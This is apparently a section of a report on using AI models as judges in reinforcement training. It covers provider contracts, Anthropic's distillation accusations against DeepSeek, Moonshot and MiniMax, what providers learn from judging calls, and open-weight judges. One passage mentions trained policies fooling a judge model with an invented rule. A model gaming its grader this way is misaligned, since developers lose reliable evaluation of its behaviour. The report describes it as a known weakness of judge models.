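Anthropic's February 2026 accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are the clearest evidence of how a provider views grading. Anthropic listed DeepSeek's "rubric-based grading tasks" as part of an illicit distillation campaign, so it evidently does not consider grading for a competitor exempt. But it also accused the three companies of using fraudulent accounts and evading its ban on commercial access from China, so the case does not show that grading alone would break the contract. Lichtenberg (2026) described the dispute in *Fortune* as part of a longer debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

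Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek but did not say how many were grading tasks. Even if all of them were, 150,000 verdicts would cover only about two 300-step runs with 256 answers per step. That many verdicts would be enough to label a substantial dataset for a reward model, but not to provide direct feedback throughout a run as long as Lee and colleagues'.

Permitted uses could also trigger the provider's defences. Anthropic says the signs of a distillation attack are huge volumes of requests in a few areas, with highly repetitive structures. Direct AI feedback looks much the same, since it sends one judging prompt tens of thousands of times with different answers. Anthropic is also developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for illicit distillation, though it says it wants to avoid degrading the service for legitimate customers. If a permitted run triggered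 such a safeguard, the judge's verdicts might get worse without any error message. A developer planning a large run would do well to get written permission first.

A company that judges with its own models avoids all of this. But Lu and colleagues' results suggested that a leading developer might get more accurate verdicts from a rival's model than from its own, and these contracts rule that out unless the rival agrees.

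### What the provider learns

Each call to the judge sends the provider a training prompt and an answer from a model that may still be secret. Over a run of 900,000 calls, the provider receives a detailed record of how that model changed, along with the rubric its developers are training it to satisfy.

The contracts limit what providers may do with this material. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic may not train on customers' content and must keep it confidential unless a law or court order requires disclosure. An Anthropic help page lists exceptions to the training rule for customers who opt in or submit feedback. OpenAI limits its use of customer content to providing the service, obeying the law and enforcing its policies. It promises to delete the content within 30 days after a contract ends, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep it.

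Anthropic said that it had used request metadata to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that it had detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic was investigating suspected violations, but these cases show how much a provider can learn about a customer's unreleased work. The risk is greatest when the provider is also a competitor.

Prompts collected from real users may also contain personal information. OpenAI requires customers to obtain any necessary consents, and to sign a healthcare agreement before sending health information protected by US law. Removing names and other identifying details reduces the privacy risk but may remove context the judge needs.

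### An open-weight judge on one's own machines

Developers can avoid most of these dependencies by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. No company can then change the model's weights without their knowledge or retire it. The developers face no rate limit, keep the prompts and answers in-house, and can read the judge's token probabilities, which are needed to calculate Lee and colleagues' weighted scores. The model's licence must still permit the intended training.

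Much of the best evidence for direct AI feedback already comes from open-weight judges. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-120b was the judge that kept its accuracy, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated judge was a version of Qwen3.8-27B. Xu and colleagues also used an open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, but called it through a rate-limited service.

Running a judge locally does not make it more accurate or harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues' policies fooled gpt-oss-120b with an invented rule, and a local copy would have the same flaw. The judge also keeps the preferences and refusals its maker built in, though developers can fine-tune it to change them. Developers also have to supply the hardware. Running the judge doubled the number of GPUs in Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges. Developers who cannot afford this can rent an open-weight judge from a hosting company.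 They then depend on that company's servers and privacy terms, but can switch to another host with the same weights if the company fails or raises its prices.

An open-weight judge may also be less capable than the best closed models. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to how much this matters, because the models that solve problems best are not always the best at marking answers.

Developers can compare an open judge with a closed one on a sample of their policy's answers before choosing. They should check the contract even for this comparison, because OpenAI restricts using its output to "develop" a competing model, which might include choosing the judge used to train that model.
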